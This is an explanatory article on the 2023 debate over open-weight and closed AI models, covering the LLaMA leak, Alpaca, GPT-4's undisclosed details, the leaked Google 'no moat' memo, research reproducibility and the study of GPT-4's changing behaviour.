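# The 2023 debate over open and closed AI models, the proposed pause and regulation

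## Model weights and the ways of releasing a model before 2023

Generative AI models are programs that learn from large collections of examples and then produce text, images or code. Their developers disagree about who should have copies of them. Some let anyone download a model, while others keep it on their own computers and let the public use it through a website or a paid service. This disagreement became a public argument in the first half of 2023, when the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked, OpenAI declined to describe how it had built GPT-4, and an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of stronger systems. Legislators were drafting rules for AI at the time and had to decide how to treat downloadable models. Developers had by then tried several ways of releasing a model, and those trials shaped what people expected in 2023.

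### What weights are, and what it means to hold them

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that a weight is the strength of one such connection. During training, the network processes a huge number of examples, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights each time the output is wrong. A language model is usually trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training produces a very long list of numbers, also called parameters, which together with some code to run it makes up the model. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters. The image generator Stable Diffusion came as what Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* called "a single file" of a few gigabytes.

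Someone who has the file can run the model on their own machine, without an account that anyone could suspend. They can inspect what happens inside the network as it handles a sentence. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a much smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues note that people use fine-tuning to adapt models to minority languages or medical note-taking, and that people can also use it to undo the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the file can also copy it and pass it on. This makes publication permanent, because the developer can't delete the copies on other people's disks even if it deletes its own download page.

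With hosted access, the model stays on its owner's computers, and the user sends requests and receives answers through a website or an API (an application programming interface, the channel by which one program sends requests to another). The user cannot look inside the model, cannot change it unless the owner offers fine-tuning, and cannot keep using a version that the owner has retired. The owner can log requests, limit their number, filter the answers, fix a flaw for everybody at once and close accounts. In a comment on open weights to the NTIA, a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-backed hacking groups that were using its models. It could not have done this if the groups had been running the weights on their own hardware. OpenAI sells hosted access, so it is not a neutral source, but it is difficult to dispute that hosting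 a model helps its owner detect and stop misuse.

(Having the file is also not quite the same as being able to use it. Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer had in 2022. A language model with 176 billion parameters takes up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and no home graphics card came anywhere near that.)

### Training compute

Weights are cheap to copy and expensive to make. The standard measure of the expense is training compute, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the total arithmetic of the whole training run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (The similar-looking FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a chip is.) For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

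C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The network performs roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter.

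*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, gives the model's size as 174.6 billion parameters and its training data as 300 billion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10²³, FLOP. The number of tokens used to train GPT-2 is a guess. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, put it at 28 billion, which gives around 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On those figures, training GPT-3 took more than a thousand times as much computation as training GPT-2.

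The estimate leaves out the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, which typically made up less than 10% of the total for models like GPT-3. Some newer models use only part of the network for each token, and for these, *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts only the active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, so counting all of them would make the estimate about thirty times too high. Fine-tuning in 2023 added so little to the total that *Inverse Scaling* ignored it. Reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good answers, needs a separate calculation, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) provides.

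Parameter counts alone can be a misleading guide to training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but by the *ÜberWeb* estimate it took more than five times the compute, because it trained on 36 trillion tokens. The formula needs both the parameter count and the token count. *Inverse Scaling* gives compute estimates for every model it evaluated except GPT-4, for which OpenAI had published neither number. A rule based on training compute faces the same difficulty, because outsiders can check it only where the developer discloses the inputs or someone makes a reasonable estimate.

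### Open-weight and open-source

In 2023 people called almost any downloadable model "open source", and many still do. Most of these models are more accurately called open-weight, which means only that anyone can download the weights. Strictly speaking, an open-source model also comes with its code and enough information about its training data for others to study how it was made and rebuild it. Software developers would add that the licence should put few limits on its use. Bengio and colleagues give Meta's Llama series as an example of the difference. Meta publishes the weights and the code for running them, but withholds the training code and attaches restrictive licence terms.

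A researcher who has only a model's weights can establish what the model does, but also needs the training data to trace a behaviour to the texts that caused it or to repeat the training. The scientific argument for openness starts from this need. Anything beyond the weights matters less for misuse, since a person who wants to run a model without its filters needs only the weights. A closed model is one that outsiders can reach only through its owner's service, or not at all.

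### Four releases, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and it could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs, which no earlier system had done so well. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published a much smaller version and held back the full weights, the dataset and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called this an experiment, admitted that other researchers could reproduce the result, and said it hoped to give the field time to discuss publication norms.

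OpenAI released the larger versions of GPT-2 in steps over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the releases: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Outside partners studied the models between releases. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found the generated text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing, from white supremacist to jihadist, and got usable synthetic propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low for a detector used alone. In its last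 post, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The nine-month staged release of GPT-2 proved less than either camp later wanted. Solaiman and colleagues had monitored public forums, but acknowledged that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. The delay also restricted access to such models less than the timetable suggests. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. The EFF, a digital-rights organisation, left open whether withholding the model was right, but objected that hinting at dangers without supporting the claims carried risks too. The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed keeping staged release but having a neutral third party choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear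 losing it if they publish critical findings.

With GPT-3, in June 2020, OpenAI stopped working towards a full release. It kept the weights private and sold access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves, and an API made misuse easier to control. The company could admit customers gradually and cut them off, whereas after an open release "access cannot be adjusted". Developers had to apply to join a private beta, and OpenAI reviewed each app before it went live. Critics later asked how much of this was motivated by caution and how much by business.

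BLOOM, released in 2022, was an attempt to build a model of the same size openly. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, complain that cost and secrecy had kept most researchers from developing language models, and that most models learned mainly from English text. Their project, BigScience, registered more than 1,200 participants from 38 countries and used a government grant to train the model on a French public supercomputer. The model had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience published the model and code under the Responsible AI License, which lets anyone download them but forbids certain uses.

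Stable Diffusion reached far more people because it was small. Stability AI, the company behind it, planned a staged release in August 2022. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes more than 10,000 testers making 1.7 million images a day, and offers the weights to researchers who applied for them. But the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to Solaiman (2023) in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August, records that users of the forum 4chan made pornographic fakes of celebrities with the reportedly leaked model. Stability AI released the model publicly on 22 August with a safety filter that was on by default and whose settings the company described as easy to adjust. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, wrote that one crucial difference from DALL-E, OpenAI's rival image generator,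 was that "they released the whole thing".

### Six levels of access

Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, was working by February 2023 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. Her paper that month sorted five years of releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. She was mainly interested in how greater openness lets outsiders audit a system better but gives its developer less control over what people do with it.

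Google's image generator Imagen is an example of a fully closed system. The developer keeps full control, and outsiders see only the samples it selects, from which they can learn little about the system's biases or actual capabilities. Gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2, gives researchers and the developer time to look for harm before the next, stronger version is released. The developer keeps control only as long as nothing leaks, and gives it up anyway if the last stage is publication.

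The next level is hosted access, as with Midjourney, an image generator that people use through a website or the chat service Discord. Many people without technical training can try the model and notice faults, and the owner can revoke access, but researchers can only enter prompts and examine the outputs. API access, the original arrangement for GPT-3, lets researchers run tests in bulk, and some owners also allow fine-tuning. Outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's models by running a standard set of tests through the API. The owner can still track users and limit their requests. Solaiman considers this level well suited to structured access, in which selected researchers get more insight into the model under certain conditions.

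Downloadable models, such as Meta's OPT-175B, allow much more thorough research, but their developers can hardly trace misuse, and users can weaken or switch off the content filters. Solaiman puts BLOOM at the fully open end, since outsiders can examine its data and documentation as well as its weights. The only remaining control is the licence, and enforcing it requires detecting a violation and paying for legal action.

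The release methods don't fit neatly on a single line. Staged release is a timetable, and Solaiman herself notes that GPT-2 would count as downloadable today. BLOOM's place depends on how one views licences. Bengio and colleagues, using a similar scale, put it one step short of fully open because of its restrictions on use. The trade-off between auditing and control still holds, at least for the weights, because the file a researcher needs for a thorough audit also lets someone else remove the filters.

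Solaiman also plotted the releases over time. After GPT-2, language models became more closed, especially large ones from large companies, while those with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed relatively open. She says that larger models may call for more care, but also that many large companies could now afford to build a model and keep it private. Her charts don't distinguish between these two motives.

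A developer can gate a model at any of these levels, admitting only people it has approved. This works tolerably well for a hosted service because the owner can withdraw access later. Solaiman called it unreliable for downloads because researchers share things with colleagues and nobody can monitor where a file goes next, but she still thought a gate was worth having as a barrier to casual sharing. In the same month, Meta offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied, and the weights were on 4chan within about a week.

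## LLaMA's weights leak and GPT-4 is kept closed, February to May 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The models were small for what they could do, and in *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) explain why. Earlier research had worked out how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. But a model also uses compute each time it answers, and a smaller model trained for longer uses less. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, and it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, training this model took about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's total. It could run on a single data-centre GPU (a graphics processor, the kind of chip that does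 most AI work).

Training the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 21 days on 2,048 GPUs. The model was competitive with Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla, neither of which the public could download. It trailed both by a few points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and Touvron and colleagues suspected this was because they had trained it on too few books. All the training text came from publicly available sources.

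Meta put the code on GitHub but approved access to the weights case by case, for academics, industry researchers, and staff of governments and civil-society groups. The licence prohibited commercial use. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) attributed slow progress on bias, toxicity and misinformation to how few researchers had full access to large models. The approvals and the licence were meant to prevent misuse.

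### The leak

Within days, the full model was on BitTorrent, as two senators later complained in a letter to Meta (U.S. Senate, 2023). BitTorrent is a file-sharing system whose users pass pieces of a file to each other as they download it, so there is no central server to switch off. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the link appeared on 4chan on Friday, 3 March.

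Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who publishes as shawwn, gave a first-hand account three days later. He started the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files he already had. One contained the download link Meta had sent the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still delivered LLaMA from Meta's servers, at 220 megabytes a second, and Presser publicized it. Meta disabled it within two hours, at around 2 a.m. Presser then took ninety minutes to put a complete copy on a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads.

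Meta then tried to use copyright law to have copies taken down. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a GitHub notice telling a user that Meta had requested the removal of a copy. In public, Meta stood by its release strategy and acknowledged only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

Meta could check applicants but couldn't control what they did with a complete working copy of the model, a weakness Solaiman had pointed out in gated downloads. One leak was enough to defeat the scheme, and every new recipient made a leak more likely. If, for illustration, each recipient independently had a 1% chance of passing the file on, the chance that none of *n* recipients did so would be 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for ten recipients, 37% for a hundred, and less than 1% for five hundred. Presser thought that Meta could identify the leaker by matching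 the link in the torrent against its records. Doing so might deter others from leaking, but it couldn't undo the leak.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had put LLaMA in "the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the public but accessible to any malicious actor who looked for it. He was right about companies and universities that respected the licence, but hobbyists were soon downloading the model too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried that because nobody knew the full capabilities of such models, each one in wide circulation gave somebody another chance to discover a dangerous capability. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reports that some advocates of open research were more hopeful and expected the leak to push developers into building safeguards.

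For the first few days, many people who got LLaMA running thought it was bad. Presser traced this to the default settings in Meta's code, which did nothing to discourage repetition. Even with better settings, LLaMA only continued a text, so someone who wanted relativity explained had to type the start of an explanation and let the model finish it. Presser expected a clever research group to turn it into something like ChatGPT within a year or two, and Stanford published a first attempt a week later.

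### Alpaca

Stanford had received LLaMA through Meta's approval process, according to VentureBeat, so its model did not depend on the leak. To build Alpaca, a model that follows instructions, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) needed a good base model and a large set of instructions with good answers. Meta had now supplied the base model, but paying people to write the instructions and answers would have been expensive.

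They got the second from OpenAI. They started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, and used them as examples in prompts asking text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI sold through its API, to write more. This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers, for less than $500 in API fees. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the new pairs, which took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

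That is 24 GPU-hours for the last step of training, the only one Stanford carried out. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a post by a university collaboration that built a similar chatbot, puts the original training of the same LLaMA model at 82,000 GPU-hours, over three thousand times as much.

The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small, the graders had built Alpaca themselves, and the prompts were everyday requests such as writing emails and social media posts. Taori and colleagues acknowledged these limits. They also found that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it had not been since 1974.

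Stanford published the data and the recipe, and asked Meta for guidance about releasing the weights. The team conceded that the recipe could help bad actors, but thought that defenders and researchers would gain more. They argued that the recipe was so simple that, once it was public, releasing the data, code and weights as well would add little risk. This holds only if people who have the recipe can also get LLaMA, as they could after its weights leaked on 3 March.

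Stanford also put up a public demo, with a filter for harmful content and a hidden statistical watermark in the output. It later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". By then, a programmer named Eric Wang had published code that repeated the fine-tuning within hours on one high-end gaming graphics card.

Wang used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA contains many tables of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all 16.8 million numbers in each. LoRA leaves the table unchanged and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin tables, one of 4,096 × *r* numbers and one of *r* × 4,096. If *r* is 8, the two hold 65,536 numbers in total, 1/256 as many as the full table. People could also share the correction as a small separate file that contained none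 of Meta's weights.

OpenAI kept its models' weights private, but Stanford could still buy enough of their output to train an imitation, Alpaca. OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use this output to develop competitors, which was one of Stanford's reasons for limiting Alpaca to academic use. The quality of such imitations became clear only in May.

### GPT-4 without the details

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March, the day after Stanford announced Alpaca. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the model passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. On the MMLU benchmark, GPT-4 got 86.4%, compared with 70.7% for the best language model from any other developer under similar conditions.

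The report has much less on how OpenAI built the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard network design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then fine-tuned it using human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the training method and how it built the dataset. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

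OpenAI was thorough about this. One part of the report describes how it predicted GPT-4's final loss (a measure of its error in guessing the next token) from much smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small models. The prediction was very accurate, a result of real scientific interest. But the accompanying chart measures compute in units of GPT-4's own, so GPT-4 sits at 1 and a reader cannot recover the number of FLOP.

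The secrecy also made the scores harder to check, because nobody outside OpenAI could search the training data for test questions. If a test's questions are in that data, a model can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. OpenAI did its own search and left out one benchmark, BIG-bench, after finding that parts of it had got into the training data by mistake.

Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, collected reactions the day after GPT-4's launch. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI argued that people need to know a model's training data to judge where it will fail, and compared the model to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted that a company may keep its methods to itself, but asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes when the model went wrong.

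Vincent also interviewed Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In 2015 Sutskever had helped write the founding announcement in which OpenAI promised to "freely collaborate" with others. Asked why the company had changed its approach, he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He thought open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. He saw "merit" in the idea that people would learn more about a model if more of them studied it, and pointed out that OpenAI gave some research institutions access. Some observers suspected that OpenAI was hiding its data for fear of copyright suits. Sutskever said that training data was technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the company could rule out pirated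 material in the data.

Sutskever told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping GPT-4 closed, although he expected that to change. He repeated this in a talk at Stanford, published on 26 April as Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He began with what he saw as the best argument for openness, that it keeps power from concentrating in the few companies that build AI, and he called open-sourcing "a great thing" for less capable models. But he said that at some level of capability publication would be obviously irresponsible, and imagined a future system that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, renting the space, hiring the technicians and doing the paperwork. The interviewer asked whether this reasoning had really driven OpenAI's decision, or whether the company had needed money from Microsoft and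 others. Sutskever replied that current capabilities were still not high enough for safety to be the driver, and that for now the field was in a "competitive phase".

By Sutskever's own account, OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret in March 2023 mainly so that rivals could not copy them. His safety argument was largely a forecast about later models. A company could sensibly adopt secrecy before it needs to, but that does little to answer Schmidt and Falcon, who were asking about the model already on sale. Sutskever also treated releasing a model's weights and disclosing how it was built as one decision. Anyone with the weights can run the model, but someone who knows only its size, training compute and data sources still has to spend a fortune building one, so publishing those details mostly helps other well-funded laboratories. His biology example is a strong argument against publishing the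 weights of a very capable model and a weaker one against describing how it was trained.

Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but objected to a company making the decision alone. She told Vincent that independent third parties should have a larger role in deciding whether a model was safe to release. OpenAI had said in the report that it would share further technical details with more outsiders, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

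### "We have no moat"

On 4 May the newsletter SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document that someone had posted anonymously on a public chat server. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, confirmed that it came from a Google researcher and said they disagreed with it. A moat, in Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, identified the writer as Luke Sernau and reported that the memo had circulated inside Google since early April. Its timeline runs to 15 April, so someone must have extended it later.

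Sernau argued that Google and OpenAI had been watching each other while open developers overtook them both. In the weeks since the leak, outsiders had run language models on phones, fine-tuned them on laptops in an evening and produced chatbots that he considered largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT. He argued that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that Google's control over how people used its models was "a fiction", since anyone whose use it forbade could switch to another model. He thought Meta had come out ahead by accident, because hobbyists around the world were now improving its architecture for free. He wanted Google to publish the weights of some of its small models.

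Sernau had good evidence for the speed and the low cost. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* recorded the progress as it happened. Programmers had compressed LLaMA by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which reduced the 7-billion-parameter model to about 3.4 gigabytes. On 11 March it ran on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, at ten seconds per token. On 13 March it ran on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later on an older phone at one second per token. Sernau's figure some weeks later was five tokens per second. The Vicuna team had fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA for about $300, using 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

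Sernau went further and wrote that the barrier to entry for "training and experimentation" had fallen to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". This was close to true for fine-tuning but false for making a base model. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA took about a million GPU-hours to train, or about $2 million at the rental price of $2 an hour that Presser quoted, before salaries and failed runs. Sernau concluded that developers no longer depended on LLaMA because Cerebras, a chip company, had trained open models from scratch, but he reported only that these models beat other open copies of GPT-3.

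Sernau's evidence on quality was weaker still. The Vicuna team had asked GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total came to 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and Sernau admitted that the method was suspect. The scoring was also generous, since the plain 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which had no training in conversation, got 74% of Vicuna's points when the two were compared. For human judgements Sernau relied on *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023), in which users rated a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA at Berkeley at least level with ChatGPT in just over half of cases. He headed this entry "Real Humans Can't Tell the Difference", although users had preferred ChatGPT outright nearly half the time.

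A larger test appeared within a week of the memo's publication. In LMSYS's Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes are used to calculate ratings like those of chess players. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) gave GPT-4 1274 points, Anthropic's Claude 1224, GPT-3.5 1155, Vicuna 1083 and Koala 1022, based on 13,000 votes. A lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). GPT-3.5 should therefore have beaten Vicuna about 60% of the time, a modest lead and fairly close to what Sernau had claimed about ChatGPT. But GPT-4 won 82% of its matches against Vicuna, excluding ties.

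Votes also overrated the open models. Later in May, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested the belief that cheap imitation had nearly closed the gap between open and closed models, citing the leaked memo as an example of that belief. All five of Koala's developers worked on the paper. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on growing amounts of ChatGPT output, then had about 70 crowd workers compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's. The workers rated around 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better.

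The researchers then tested the models' factual knowledge with Natural Questions. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before the imitation training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. Coding and general knowledge did not improve either. The models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. In one example, the imitation's explanation of a machine-learning method was as confident and well organised as ChatGPT's but completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors.

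Imitation worked much better on a narrow target. After training on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers modeled on Natural Questions, the same LLaMA scored 27. The imitations also became less toxic, because they learned from ChatGPT's outputs to decline certain requests. Gudibande and colleagues had tried only fairly simple methods. They also warned that some of the test questions might have been in ChatGPT's training data, which they could not check because OpenAI had not published it. Still, scores rose steadily with larger base models but not with more imitation data. This contradicts Sernau's claim that quick improvements to small models would eventually outweigh a large model's head start, at least for the methods in use that spring.

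According to techyes, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later said he believed the memo was real and disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail. Sernau had underestimated the advantage of a company that could afford to train a strong base model. His view of Meta was sounder, since Meta could afford to train such a model and had seen what outsiders would do with it. By June, VentureBeat was reporting that Meta planned to make the next LLaMA available for commercial use.

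## The scientific and ethical case for open models

On Monday, 20 March 2023, six days after announcing GPT-4, OpenAI emailed users of Codex to say that it would shut the model down that Thursday. Codex was a version of GPT-3 trained to write computer code, and OpenAI had offered it through the API since 2021 as a free test product. A user copied the email into *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI advised everyone in the email to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Switching was not simple for one developer in the thread, who used prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, because the replacement accepted only 4,096.

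Scientists had a harder problem because their published results depended on Codex, which was about to disappear. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, found 96 computer-science papers on the preprint server arXiv that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was an undercount, since many papers appear elsewhere, although some of the 96 may have discussed Codex without using it. Anyone who wanted to check one of these results would now have to use another model. If they couldn't reproduce the result, they wouldn't know whether the original paper was wrong or the new model behaved differently.

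OpenAI partly gave way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we didn't realize how much people liked this model" and promised to keep it running for researchers. A spokesman said Codex had always been a free beta with heavy limits. That is a fair answer to a company that built a product on Codex, but it doesn't help a scientist trying to check a paper. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that researchers had to apply through a form, that OpenAI decided who qualified, and that access would last only for an unspecified "limited period of time". OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, lists two shutdown dates for the main Codex model, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024, so approved researchers probably got about nine more months. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested BLOOM as an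 alternative. It may have been worse at writing code, but researchers could keep their own copies, which no company could withdraw.

### Closed models as baselines

A paper that proposes a new method usually compares it with an established one, called the baseline. By the spring of 2023, many researchers in natural language processing (the field that studies language models) worried that reviewers would reject any paper without a comparison to ChatGPT or GPT-4. *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, which Rogers (2023) wrote with help from nine colleagues, proposed a rule that a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible "cannot be considered a requisite baseline".

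Her definition of open was stricter than open-weight. People had to be able to download the model, run it offline, and keep sharing it after its developer stopped offering it. The developer also had to document the training data for each version. The model had to be "reasonably reproducible", meaning that outsiders had enough code and information to train it again if they had the hardware. BLOOM met the definition, even though hardly anyone could afford the supercomputer needed to retrain it, but LLaMA, which Meta gave only to approved applicants, did not.

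If a team modifies the standard Transformer design and compares the result with GPT-4, it cannot tell why one model scores higher. GPT-4 may be larger, have better training data, or already contain the same modification. Its training data may also have included the test questions. The team learns only that some unknown combination of methods and data can reach a certain score. Rogers thought this worth knowing as an upper bound, but useless for judging whether the modification was a good idea.

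Testing a hosted model also tends to spoil the test, because the researcher has to send the questions to the model's owner. By default, OpenAI could use ChatGPT conversations for training. Until 1 March 2023 the same was true of API data, so Rogers assumed that OpenAI already had most public benchmarks. The creators of a new benchmark could opt out, but one careless colleague could still give the questions away. She saw a similar problem with research on bias, because a company can patch the particular output that a researcher reports and leave the training data as it is. For the image generator DALL-E 2, OpenAI added gender and identity terms to prompts at random, which made the pictures look more diverse without changing what the model had learned.

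One possible way around contamination is to ask for something so odd that it can't have been in the training data. ChatGPT was well known for a fable, in the style of the King James Bible, about a peanut butter sandwich stuck in a VCR. Rogers's group repeated the request but accidentally typed "CVR". The biblical style was still perfect, but the advice was generic guidance on cleaning something sticky off an electrical device. ChatGPT later said that it didn't know what a CVR was, and when the group corrected the typo, it gave the same useless instructions. Rogers suspected that the impressive part was paraphrase in a style for which the training data held plenty of examples, but nobody could check this without the data.

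Rogers still considered independent analysis of commercial systems "strictly necessary". She recommended studying how people use them and documenting real harms, while avoiding lists of specific errors that a company could patch to hide a deeper fault. Her advice against such lists is the least convincing part of her argument, because a superficial patch may make the company look better but also protects later users from that error.

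Her rule had some effect. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the field's main conferences, now advises reviewers not to ask for closed baselines, as Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) report in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* The publication ethics policy of the ACL, the field's professional association, encourages authors who need language models to choose "ethically-sourced and open" ones. But Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other venue with a policy on studying closed models, and they cite surveys that found researchers commonly use such models, often increasingly so.

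### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Rogers had also warned that a hosted model might change while someone was studying it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tried to measure this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, released in July. They compared the March and June snapshots, or dated versions, of GPT-4 then available through OpenAI's API. They asked both whether each of the same 500 numbers was prime (divisible only by 1 and itself) and told them to think step by step. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, while GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average answer also fell from 821 characters to about four, as the June version skipped the reasoning and answered only "No".

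Many users already believed that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, which the company denied, and they took the paper as proof. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the data. As they wrote in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, all 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. In general,

accuracy = π × (share of primes called prime) + (1 − π) × (share of composites called composite)

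where π is the proportion of primes in the test and a composite is a number that is not prime. Here π was 1, so the second term vanished and the score measured only how often a model said yes. A program that printed "yes" without looking at the number would have scored 100%, and one that printed "no" would have scored zero. Neither knows anything about primes, and on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites both would score 50%.

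Narayanan and Kapoor then tested the models on composite numbers, which the original test had left out. They made 500 composites by multiplying pairs of primes, and excluded any number with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. The March version's answers were longer, but it usually listed the divisors it needed to try and then gave a result without trying them. GPT-3.5 was guessing as well, and Narayanan and Kapoor judged all four models "equally awful" at the task.

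They explained the change by distinguishing what a model can do from what it does in response to a given prompt. A model gets its capabilities from pretraining, which takes months and which companies don't repeat. Companies regularly fine-tune a model, which can bring out a capability or suppress it. GPT-4's behavior had changed, which is no evidence that it had lost an ability. Another alarming result also reflected a change in behavior. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the researchers had not tested whether the code worked without them.

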